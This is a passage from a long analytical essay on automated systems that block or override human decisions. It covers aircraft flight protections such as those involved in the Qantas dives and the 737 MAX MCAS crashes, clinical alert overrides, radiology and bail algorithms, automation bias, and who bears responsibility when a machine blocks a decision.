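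The captain pulled back at once, but his sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The dive threw people against the ceiling, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before it began climbing back to its cruising height. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft dived again, less steeply, and the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

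By the second dive, a different computer had taken charge, but it used the same algorithm. Separate teams had written the software for each computer's two channels, but from the same specification. The spare computers could replace a broken one, but they shared any mistake in the design. After the second dive, the aircraft reverted to alternate law, and the captain flew it by hand to Learmonth, landing 50 minutes after the first dive.

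The designers had limited what such an error could do near the ground. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after the angle of attack had been too high for two seconds, and the computers would reject a false reading after one second. The high-speed correction did not operate with the landing gear or flaps down. The ATSB considered a worse outcome from this flaw very unlikely, and knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus rewrote the algorithm. Nobody can count the stalls that hard limits have prevented, so one accident of this kind does not show that they do more harm than good.

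### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) lowered the nose when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the pilots were flying by hand. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface of the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six and a half minutes. The captain brought it back up with the electric trim switch on his control wheel, but each use reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too brief. The stabiliser moved almost to its nose-down limit, and pulling the control column with more than 100 pounds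 of force could not raise the nose. All 189 people on board died.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution, a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The flight manual did not mention MCAS, and the fault also set off several warnings, including a stall warning that shook the captain's control column throughout the flight.

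Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as "major", a category that did not require a second sensor. The next category, "hazardous", allows only about one failure in 10 million flight hours and generally requires two sensors. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about three seconds. It had also increased the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the nose-down limit.

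On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and MCAS lowered the plane's nose. The crew cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, but then could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. After they restored the power, MCAS lowered the nose again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board. AirInsight, an aviation news site, quotes the Ethiopian investigators as calling the control forces "physically unmanageable".

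The Ethiopian Airplane Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) names repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause, according to Werfelman's *Uncommanded Inputs* (2023). US investigators countered that the pilots could have recovered by properly following the existing procedures, as Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports. French investigators were also critical, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Both views can be partly right, because the cutout switches did stop MCAS, but the crew had to use them early, while they could still move the tail by hand.

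Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column alone.

### Where a limit becomes a command

A pure limit gives the pilot whatever angle of attack they ask for, up to a maximum. The Airbus protection acts as a veto of this kind only while the measured angle is below the maximum. Above it, the protection steers the aircraft itself, because the only way to enforce a limit that has already been passed is to push the nose down. On the Qantas flight, the captain was asking for level flight, well within the limit, but false data indicated that the aircraft had passed it, so the aircraft dived.

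A train is safe once it has stopped, with no further action needed. When a process has no such safe state, designers have to choose a manoeuvre that brings it back within its limits, which gives the machine some power to act as well as to veto.

MCAS went further by repeatedly issuing commands of its own, which in Montesquieu's terms is a power to enact. It did not reject the pilots' commands, and their trim switches worked every time. Pulling back the control column on a 737 normally interrupts any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing had disabled this function while MCAS was active, so the pilots lost part of what Montesquieu called the power to prevent.

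An MCAS error could also do more damage than an error in the Qantas aircraft's system. Each Qantas dive ended within seconds, and at 37,000 feet the aircraft had room to recover. The effects of MCAS added up with each activation, and at about 5,000 feet the aircraft had much less room.

### Avoiding the ground

A machine's power to steer can also save lives. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls it upright, pulls up at about 5*g* and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system.

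The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor radioed him to pull up, but the system pulled the plane up first. Neither a warning nor a block that waited for the pilot to respond could have worked. In Inagaki and Sheridan's formula, *w*, the chance that a person acts on a warning, is zero when the person is unconscious.

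These successes are better evidence than most counts of correctly blocked decisions, because engineers can extend a diving aircraft's recorded path and see where it would have hit the ground.

The designers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not interfering with the pilot, and third to avoiding the collision. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment when it can still pull up in time. A competent pilot who is flying low on purpose will nearly always have turned away by then, so few of its interventions are unnecessary. The delay would make less sense on an airliner, which cannot pull up as sharply and carries passengers who may not be strapped in.

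The system's success also depends on a trigger that hardly anyone would dispute. A pilot almost never has a good reason to fly into a hillside, and maps already show where the hillsides are. It is much harder to write a trigger for a pilot's choice between two bad runways, or an operator's choice of which pump to shut down.

### What regulators allow learned systems to do

All these protective systems follow rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. After the Qantas accident, Airbus reproduced the first dive in simulation and could identify the step in the algorithm that let the spike through. Engineers could also replay false data through a learned model, but they might find no single step to correct, and retraining the model could introduce a new error elsewhere.

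Testing alone cannot show that failures are rare enough. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure occurs less than once in 10 million flight hours, engineers need about 30 million hours without one. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted 93,406 flight hours in 2008 for the 22 A330s flown by Qantas and its partner Jetstar. At that rate, the fleet would need more than 320 years. Regulators therefore want evidence about how a system works as well as how it has performed. For a learned model, evidence about how it works is the hardest kind to obtain.

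The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, leaving more independent systems for later. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI. In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. A fixed model can at least behave on the aircraft as it did in tests.

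ACAS X, which warns airliner crews of an impending collision with another aircraft, may be the approved system most similar to a learned trigger. Its developers had a computer work out the best advice for each situation from a model of how aircraft move, rather than writing the rules by hand. They stored the results in fixed tables that engineers can test against millions of simulated encounters. ACAS X normally advises the pilots to climb or descend, and they decide whether to comply.

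American nuclear rules make a learned trigger difficult to approve, even without mentioning AI. The older standard requires a protective action to happen "at values of the variables established in the design bases", meaning limits that the plant's designers chose and justified in advance. A risk score of 0.2 could serve as such a limit, but the designers would have to show that the score reliably reaches 0.2 before the fuel is in danger. At an NRC meeting, staff discussed moving to the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, which adds guidance on failures that affect several channels at once. Identical copies of a learned model would be prone to such failures.

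Railways have mostly used learned systems to inspect track and detect obstacles. Train protection systems still apply the brakes based on fixed calculations of speed and braking distance. Railways are the best place to try letting a learned system block human decisions, because a false alarm from an obstacle detector would usually only stop the train. However, the Daegu fire shows why someone must still be able to move the train.

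Engineers using a learned component in a dangerous process often add a simple fixed-rule monitor that takes control if the component's output goes beyond safe limits. The monitor, an older kind of machine, can therefore veto the learned component, but this works only if the monitor has a safe state, or at least a safe manoeuvre, to fall back on.

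## Who may override a block, and how well they judge

The second train at Daegu could not leave a burning station because a fire detector had cut the power. Overrides exist for cases like this, when a block is wrong or has become dangerous. But they also let people undo blocks that were right, so their value depends on who can use them and how well that person judges.

### Who holds the override

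A doctor can override a soft block in seconds, but nobody else checks the decision, and a doctor who has misunderstood a dose may well dismiss the warning about it. If a hard block needs a pharmacist to release it, the decision goes to someone who did not make the original mistake, but reaching the pharmacist and explaining the case might take ten minutes on a weekday and far longer at night.

When only a few named people can override a block, as in British trading firms, an organisation can train them well and review what they do, but everyone else waits longer. If nobody can override a block, staff spend no time phoning for an override, but every false block stays in place.

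A second person who must approve an override may be less independent than they appear. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a bail system in which an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The officers who prepare the judge's report need a supervisor's approval to recommend departing from the algorithm. They recommend departing from it in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. The supervisor may fear bad publicity about a released defendant as much as the officer does, and if so, requiring the supervisor's approval does little to correct that bias.

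Delay also leads people to bypass the check. Many hospitals keep drugs in automated cabinets, where an override lets a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has verified the prescription. The review *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* cites studies in which nurses often used this override when nothing was urgent, and one in which queues at the cabinets encouraged them to use it.

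### How often clinicians override alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of the alerts. Reviewers, who checked the reasons against patients' charts and published guidelines, judged between 29 and 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate. The ranges differ by type of alert:

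| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

These ranges are wide partly because each research team wrote its own criteria, although reviewers within a team mostly agreed with one another. Poly and colleagues list a study that found only 12 per cent of kidney-alert overrides appropriate, which is below the range they give. Five of the 23 studies looked for harm after inappropriate overrides, and all five found an increase in harm.

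Later studies vary just as much. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92 per cent of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020, according to Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. But *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that clinicians overrode only 37 per cent of 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Of the 882 overrides, 845 were for patients who had taken such painkillers before. For other patients, clinicians overrode 37 of 949 alerts, or 4 per cent. Clinicians seem to have relied on patients' past use of these drugs, which is relevant, though tolerating a drug once does not prove that a patient can safely take it again.

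A high share of appropriate overrides does not prove good judgement. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found that only 28 were clinically relevant. A doctor who overrode all 382 without reading them would have been right 93 per cent of the time. A hospital also has to check how often people override correct blocks to learn whether they can tell them from false ones. That error rate decided the comparison between overridable and absolute blocks.

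### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that develops when people see too many alerts, most of them unnecessary. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how overriding becomes a habit, so clinicians miss the alerts that matter. A narrative review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), explains this as a shift from deliberate reasoning to quick rules of thumb. It cites a study of British nurses, which found that those who saw more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them and felt less vigilant than those who saw fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and collected data at only one point in time, so it cannot show that the alerts caused the difference.

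Making people give a reason does not necessarily make them stop and think. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a soft block, an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure that appeared as soon as a doctor opened the patient's chart. The doctor had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts and deferred another 182 by clicking "remind me next visit", the only way to decline the alert without giving a reason. One doctor typed, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA is an alert). Four patients later told their doctors about drugs apparently ordered by mistake through the alert.

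The alert worked despite the overrides. In the same trial, doctors who saw it placed orders in line with its advice for 49.9 per cent of patients, compared with 34.6 per cent in the group without it, and their patients' blood pressure fell further. Some doctors evidently overrode the alert, finished talking to the patient and then did roughly what it recommended, so the override count alone would wrongly suggest that the alert had failed.

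Hospitals can reduce alert fatigue by reserving interruptions for the most dangerous orders, or by using a model that learns which alerts each prescriber ignores and hides them. The second method is flawed for anything as serious as a block, because if fatigue has led a doctor to ignore important alerts, the model will learn to hide those too.

### Radiologists and blood clots in the lung

The best-known recent figures in favour of human overrides come from a radiology study cited in the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, which says radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2 per cent of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. Researchers at Northwell Health, an American hospital group, studied software from the company Aidoc that looks for blood clots in the lungs. According to Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, radiologists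 and the software agreed on 97.8 per cent of 32,501 scans. Specialist chest radiologists reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original radiologist in 88.7 per cent of them and with the software in the rest.

That makes about 715 disagreements. In 483 of them, about two-thirds, the radiologist found a clot that the software had not flagged. If the software could have vetoed any clot diagnosis it had not flagged, it would have blocked these 483 correct diagnoses, and without an override those patients might have gone untreated.

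The exact success rate is less certain. In results the same project presented at a 2024 conference, the software was right in 23 per cent of disagreements, twice the published figure (AuntMinnie, *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*). The specialists also reviewed only disagreements, so the study could not count clots that both the radiologist and the software had missed.

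Older evidence suggests the opposite. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (2023) compared radiologists' reports on 3,316 patients with the output of clot-detecting software. The reports missed 60 clots and the software missed 23. The two differed on 95 patients, and the software was right about roughly seven in ten of them. Most of the clots the radiologists missed were in the smallest branches of the arteries.

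Doctors and software together can still make fewer errors than either alone. In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (2026), the software alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and radiologists using the software made 7. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) found that when at least five of seven radiologists contradicted the software, they were right in 76 of 86 cases. The children had a rare disease that makes bones brittle, and the software's training data may have included few such cases. Agreement among five experts is also a much stronger check than one doctor's override.

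### Judges and bail predictions

Angelova and colleagues found a result much less favourable to people when they studied bail decisions in a large American city. Judges there saw the algorithm's risk scores and recommendation but made the final decision. According to NBER's summary of the work, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

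A judge may override the algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged the defendant, or because she prefers to release more people. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how many of the 70 with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again, and compared that with the judge's actual results. As in the earlier bail research, they used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

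Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done at least as well by flipping a coin. Angelova and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2025 with the same main results.

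Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified the good ones by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the ability to pay bail, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Worse judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became less willing to release unrelated defendants.

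Outside pressure can affect overrides without improving them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. A recommendation may itself make one choice safer for the judge. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* reports a natural experiment in which lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent.

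### What the person knows that the machine does not

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Effects are in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. Where the AI alone was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

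In one set of experiments, participants saw an AI's prediction and then decided for themselves. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Showing participants an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

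These findings fit the radiology and bail results reasonably well. An override helps when the person has information the machine lacks or is better at judging the same facts. Radiologists train for years to read scans and can also see why a doctor ordered one. Bail judges have extra information too, but most of them use it badly. To improve on the machine, a person with extra information still has to tell which of it matters.

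Some of the comments that doctors typed in Samal and colleagues' study gave a fact that justifies an override, such as a past life-threatening reaction to the recommended drug, but a comment like "will monitor" does not. A learned trigger makes such facts harder to use, because the doctor may not know whether the model already accounts for the patient's weak kidneys, and may override the block because of them even when it does.

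The experiments are a limited guide to current systems because they tested advice rather than blocks, and all predate mid-2023. AI has improved a great deal since then, so human overrides probably now make results worse on average in more tasks. However, even improved systems lack facts that nobody has recorded.

### Automation bias

Alert fatigue makes people override too much, while automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes them override too little. Automation bias helps explain the mistakes that Lyell's students made when the alerts failed. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a partly self-driving car crash into an object.

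Automation bias is hard to distinguish from justified trust. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans in another hospital system that used AI to detect lung clots. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the software flagged, but by the second year only 12 per cent. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking properly. Patients' death rates stayed about the same, which is reassuring, but death rates are too crude a measure to show which explanation is right.

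Follow-up scans also leave it unclear whether the radiologist or the software was right. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software had not found, and the patient returned for another scan within 30 days, radiologist and software both saw no clot on the new scan in 54 per cent of cases. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the software flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. If a hospital lets any radiologist override a block, whether the block stands will therefore depend partly on who reads the scan.

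Airlines have some experience in keeping people able to override automation. They teach pilots how it fails as well as how it works, and encourage them to fly by hand from time to time. A pharmacist who has not checked a dose unaided for years may need similar practice.

### Control in the design or at the moment of decision

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-minute overrides are least reliable where the stakes are highest. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van and must judge from a van's movements and timing whether to attack it. Santoro argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. The acceptable level of risk to civilians in stopping a threat is a matter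 for military doctrine and law, and he wants people to settle it when they design the system. During operations, they would watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of second-guessing each decision.

Designers, however, cannot foresee every case. Santoro replies that a situation too unusual for a model trained on extensive data would probably be too unusual for a tired soldier as well. This is a fair answer for an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses", and he limits his claim to that case. But suppose a villager has just told the soldier that the van is carrying a woman in labour. The soldier then has information that the model never received, and he needs only the power to act on it, even if his intuition is no better than the model's.

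Three Mile Island supports Santoro's case against human judgement under pressure, since one misleading gauge led the operators to cut the cooling within minutes. The bail study suggests that people can judge badly even without such time pressure. But Santoro is writing about systems that choose targets, whereas a veto only stops an action. If the block leaves things in a safe state, the person has time to find out more before overriding it, and Santoro's case is much weaker. It remains strong in a cockpit or a reactor control room.

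### Emergency powers to break a rule

Aviation and nuclear law deal with unforeseen cases by letting a responsible person break the rules and explain afterwards. Under the American regulation 14 CFR 91.3(b), a pilot in command who faces an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action may deviate from the general flight rules as far as necessary to handle it. The pilot doesn't need permission, but must send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report if it asks for one.

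The equivalent rule for reactors, 10 CFR 50.54(x), is stricter. In an emergency, a company that runs a reactor may depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications only if the departure is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. A senior operator with a federal licence must approve the departure first, and the company must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour.

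Both rules save time by leaving most of the independent checking until afterwards. The reactor rule still requires a second check beforehand, which adds little delay because reactors already have senior operators on duty. Later review cannot undo the harm from a bad decision, but it gives people a reason to use the power sparingly and shows the regulator where the ordinary rules failed.

These powers remove a legal obstacle but have no effect on a machine. A legal right to deviate would not have helped the Qantas captain during the 1.8 seconds when his sidestick did nothing. A hospital that wanted a similar emergency power would have to build a way past the block into its software and appoint someone to examine each use. If nobody examines them, the block becomes an ordinary soft block, and clinicians may get as used to clicking through it as through any other alert.

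## Who answers for a blocked decision

At two in the morning, an ambulance brings a farm worker to a small hospital. He has swallowed an organophosphate insecticide, and his lungs are filling with fluid. The antidote is atropine, which doctors also use to treat a slow heartbeat. For that they normally stop at 3 mg in total, but a badly poisoned patient may need tens of milligrams in the first hour. The doctor gives him the 3 mg on the emergency trolley and orders another 20 mg. The hospital's software blocks the order, so the drug cabinet stays locked. Only the on-call pharmacist can override the block, and he is on the phone to another ward. The patient dies before the doctor gets through.

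In this invented case, who is responsible depends partly on what triggered the block. It might have been a hospital committee's rule blocking any atropine beyond 3 mg. Or a learned model might have estimated the order's risk of serious harm at 0.31, when the committee had set the software to block anything above 0.2.

### What each person could have known and done

The doctor knew the diagnosis, the right dose and the danger of waiting. She could keep ringing the pharmacist and send a nurse to look for atropine on other wards. If she did both, she probably did all that anyone could ask of her.

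The hospital's managers could have known that a patient like him would arrive eventually, though not on which night. Suppose doctors place 2,000 urgent orders a year at night, the software wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of them, and the pharmacist can't be reached for one call in ten. The hospital should then expect two false blocks a year, and one every five years that nobody can override in time. Either putting a second pharmacist on call or exempting the emergency department from the block would have made such a death much less likely.

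How much the committee is to blame depends on what triggered the block. A committee that set a flat limit of 3 mg on atropine made an ordinary mistake, since any textbook on poisoning lists the larger doses and one conversation with an emergency doctor would have prevented it. A committee that chose a threshold of 0.2 for a model has a better excuse, because it saw test results averaged over thousands of orders. If only three of those orders were for poisoned patients, the results could not have shown that the model was wrong about them.

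The developer could have found out how few poisonings the training records contained, and it could have warned its customers or made the model return no result for orders unlike those it was trained on. But if the developer sold the model to give warnings, it may not have foreseen that a hospital would use it to block orders outright with only one pharmacist on duty. European law may shift some of the developer's duties to the hospital in that case. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an organisation can take on the provider's obligations if it substantially modifies a high-risk AI system or gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

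Someone forgot a well-known exception to the fixed limit and can be asked why, but everyone involved with the learned trigger has at least a partial excuse.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this problem arises because machines can learn. We traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. But the makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, in principle, predict its behaviour, so he thought it unfair to hold them responsible for it. He concluded that society must either do without such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

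The argument is stronger for a single block than for a policy of blocking. Nobody could have predicted the score of 0.31, but the managers could have predicted roughly one fatal delay every five years and staffed the night shift accordingly. An employer who sends out a hundred vans cannot predict which one will crash, but we still expect the employer to maintain the brakes. The comparison holds only while the rate stays roughly the same. A model's error rate can change when engineers retrain it or when a different kind of patient arrives, as the developers of the urinary-tract model found during silent running, so the managers would have to keep measuring it.

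In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think Matthias described only one of at least four gaps, the gap in culpability. Culpability means deserving blame for wrongdoing, and it requires intention, foresight or control. They point out that large organisations produced such gaps long before computers could learn, because many people each contribute a little to the harm. The fixed atropine limit could also have created one. The committee may have assumed that the emergency department would ask for exceptions, while the department assumed that the committee had already considered them.

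They call the duty to explain one's reasons to other people "moral accountability", and their example is a doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to the patient. The doctor in the atropine case, by contrast, can explain everything she decided, but the software blocked her decision. If the family asks why the man went without the antidote, she can only say that the software stopped her. If the trigger was learned, perhaps nobody can say much more about why it blocked this particular order.

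Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a forum, such as a parliament, that can question and judge them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite research on government agencies in which computer systems moved discretion from the officials who met citizens to the IT experts and data analysts who set up the systems. A dose limit similarly moves discretion away from clinicians at the bedside. If a company owns the model and keeps its workings secret, a public hospital may be unable to explain the block even when it wants to.

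The remaining gap concerns active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. People may not realise they have this duty, or may lack the skill or motivation to carry it out. This gap may be the most serious for a machine veto, because false blocks leave little trace. Unless someone properly investigates the farm worker's death, the monthly report will count the blocked atropine order as an overdose that the software prevented.

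Some philosophers doubt that a gap in culpability matters much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss one such argument, in which Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and we accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller argue that society may accept the same from AI if designers make failures as rare as is technically feasible and keep the risk to each individual low. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we know what reasonable care is for bridges, but that it is still in dispute for AI. The risk from a block is also unlikely to fall evenly, since a trigger that suits most patients will tend to stop treatment for the unusual ones, who may gain nothing in return.

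### Harm from something not done

The software left the man without an antidote but did not poison him. Failing to help is often less blameworthy than doing harm, both morally and legally. That distinction gives the hospital little defense, because it already has a duty to treat its patients.

Someone who stops a rescue is more likely to be liable than someone who fails to attempt one. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), a driver who had crashed on an icy road was warning others, but stopped after the police came. The officers then left, and another crash killed a man. The UK Supreme Court accepted that people can owe a duty to take care not to prevent someone else from protecting others, if they know or ought to know that they are doing so. The claim failed because the facts alleged did not show that the officers should have known about the driver's warnings. A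 hospital that installs software that can block treatment decisions, however, knows that it will sometimes stop a doctor who is trying to save a patient. No court seems to have applied the principle to software yet.

Proving that the block caused the death is harder. In a negligence claim, English courts normally ask whether treatment would more likely than not have saved the patient. Suppose false blocks deny a drug to 100 patients, each of whom had a 40 per cent chance of survival with it and none without it. About 40 of them die who would have lived with the drug, yet all 100 families would lose their claims, because each patient would probably have died anyway. If the software instead lets a massive overdose through, a blood test may be enough to show what happened. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives hospitals a stronger reason to prevent overdoses than to prevent false blocks, much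 as British banks bear more of the cost of a missed fraud than of a needless delay.

### The moral crumple zone

Even when responsibility for a failure is unclear, people may still find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure of a complex automated system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. Elish named the pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

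One of Elish's examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. When Elish wrote, the driver was facing possible criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against inattentive drivers.

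A hard block should protect the doctor from blame, since the records show that she ordered the right drug and could do nothing more. But the blame may instead fall on the pharmacist, who was the only person able to release the atropine and was on another call because of a rota somebody else wrote.

A soft block exposes the doctor most. Suppose she could have overridden the atropine block herself but hesitated, looked up the dose and lost ten minutes. The hospital could then say that its software never prevented anything, because the override button was on the screen. That would be true, but it would also help the hospital avoid blame if it had installed the block to make doctors hesitate. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, warns organisations against adding a human to an automated process to deflect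 accountability for the system's decisions.

### When a person overrides a correct block

In the opposite case, responsibility looks simple. Suppose software blocks the 375 mg of amphotericin B from the ISMP column, the doctor types "dose confirmed" to override it, and the patient dies. The doctor had the warning, the power to heed it and time to check, and the software recorded her name and reason.

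Three Mile Island, where the operators cut back emergency cooling that the reactor needed, shows how such a record can mislead. Elish recounts that within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error, and that a journalist later said in a documentary that the plant "would have saved itself" if the operators had not intervened. Elish accepts that they made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water, and the clogged pipe that set off the accident had been causing trouble for weeks while managers kept the reactor running. The operators' mistake was the last one made and was easy for outsiders to understand.

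A doctor's fatal override may have a similar history. If she saw forty false alerts that week, the hospital helped create the habit that led her to dismiss the correct one. She is then less to blame, but still at fault, because even a very tired doctor should double-check a threefold overdose of a toxic drug. The people who chose a trigger that caused so many false alerts are also partly answerable.

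The records are lopsided for soft blocks in general, as the table shows.

| The block was | The doctor | Effect on the patient | What the hospital is likely to have on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | accepts it | Avoids harm | A prevented error |
| Correct | overrides it | May suffer harm from the drug | The warning, the doctor's name and her reason |
| False | accepts it | May suffer harm from going without the drug | Apparently, a prevented error |
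| False | overrides it | Gets the right treatment | An ignored warning |

A doctor who looks only at her own record will notice that accepting a block never counts against her.

### Fear of blame and the de facto veto

A soft block becomes a veto in practice if people are too afraid to override it. Suppose overriding a correct block and accepting a false one would do a patient equal harm. The doctor should then override whenever the block is more likely to be wrong than right. Now suppose she would also be sued for a wrong override, but nobody would blame her for accepting a false block. If the lawsuit matters as much to her as the harm to the patient, she will override only if she is more than two-thirds sure the block is wrong. If it matters four times as much, she will have to be more than five-sixths sure.

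Experiments with potential jurors suggest that such fears have some basis. In a 2021 study by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system, accepted or rejected it, and harmed the patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not judge the doctor less harshly for rejecting it. Blocking a dose above the published maximum usually amounts to recommending standard care, so overriding the block is the riskier choice for the doctor.

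Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults about a hypothetical radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed. About 56 per cent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, about 73 per cent when an AI had spotted the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and about 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too. The radiologist therefore faced more legal risk after disagreeing with a correct AI than after agreeing with a mistaken one.

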